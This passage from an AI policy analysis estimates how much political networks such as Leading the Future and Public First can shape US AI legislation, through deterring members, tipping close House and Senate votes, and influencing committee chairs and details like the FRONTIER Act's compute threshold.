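All three shares are assumptions. No study has measured this effect for AI, and the evidence from crypto doesn't separate it from other causes well enough to give an estimate. If fear changes the vote of even one member out of 535, deterrence has as much effect as all the changed nominations in the middle case.

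The highest of these figures looks too high for an open vote on preemption but more plausible for a technical amendment that few voters notice. The two networks' threats also partly cancel out. If Leading the Future deters five members from supporting a strict amendment and Public First deters four from opposing it, the amendment loses only one vote on balance.

Deterrence can also disappear quickly. Members may stop fearing a network after it has one bad election, whereas a changed nomination matters for as long as the member stays in office. If Hashim is right that members already fear Leading the Future less, deterrence affected more votes in early 2026 than it will in 2027.

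### When one vote or one chair decides

A changed vote affects the law only if the result is close. Suppose the number of House members supporting an AI bill could be anything from 178 to 258, with every total equally likely. One extra yes vote changes the result only if the bill would otherwise have had exactly 217, which is one possibility in 81. Adding an expected 0.9 yes votes would therefore have about a 1% chance of deciding whether the bill passes. The real chance is higher for bills that divide the House evenly and close to zero for measures like the 2025 Senate amendment.

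With a large Democratic majority in the House, the closest count in 2027 will probably be in the Senate. If anywhere from 50 to 70 senators could support a bill, one senator has about a 5% chance of deciding the vote to end debate, four times a House member's chance in the previous example. But the networks entered few Senate primaries, and Leading the Future's candidate in its most expensive Senate race lost in November. The networks are more likely to influence the Senate by worrying or reassuring the few Republicans whose votes Democrats need.

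One vote can also decide the outcome when leaders put AI provisions into a larger bill. Greene's vote in May 2025 is the best example, although she was not thinking about AI when she cast it. A network cannot plan for such a vote, because it would have to know years in advance which bill will pass by one vote and which of the members it backed would be willing to vote against that bill.

Committee chairs have power more often than other members. The chairs of the two House committees that received the FRONTIER Act could decide whether its successor gets a hearing and which draft their members amend. A newcomer whom a network helps nominate will not become a chair for many years. The network would have more influence if it protected a future chair from a primary challenger or made a current chair worry about facing one.

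Committees also settle important details. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), for example, lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law until Congress amended it. A committee of about 50 members could fix this by changing "increase" to "adjust." One member could decide a close committee vote on that change, and most of Congress would never vote on it separately.
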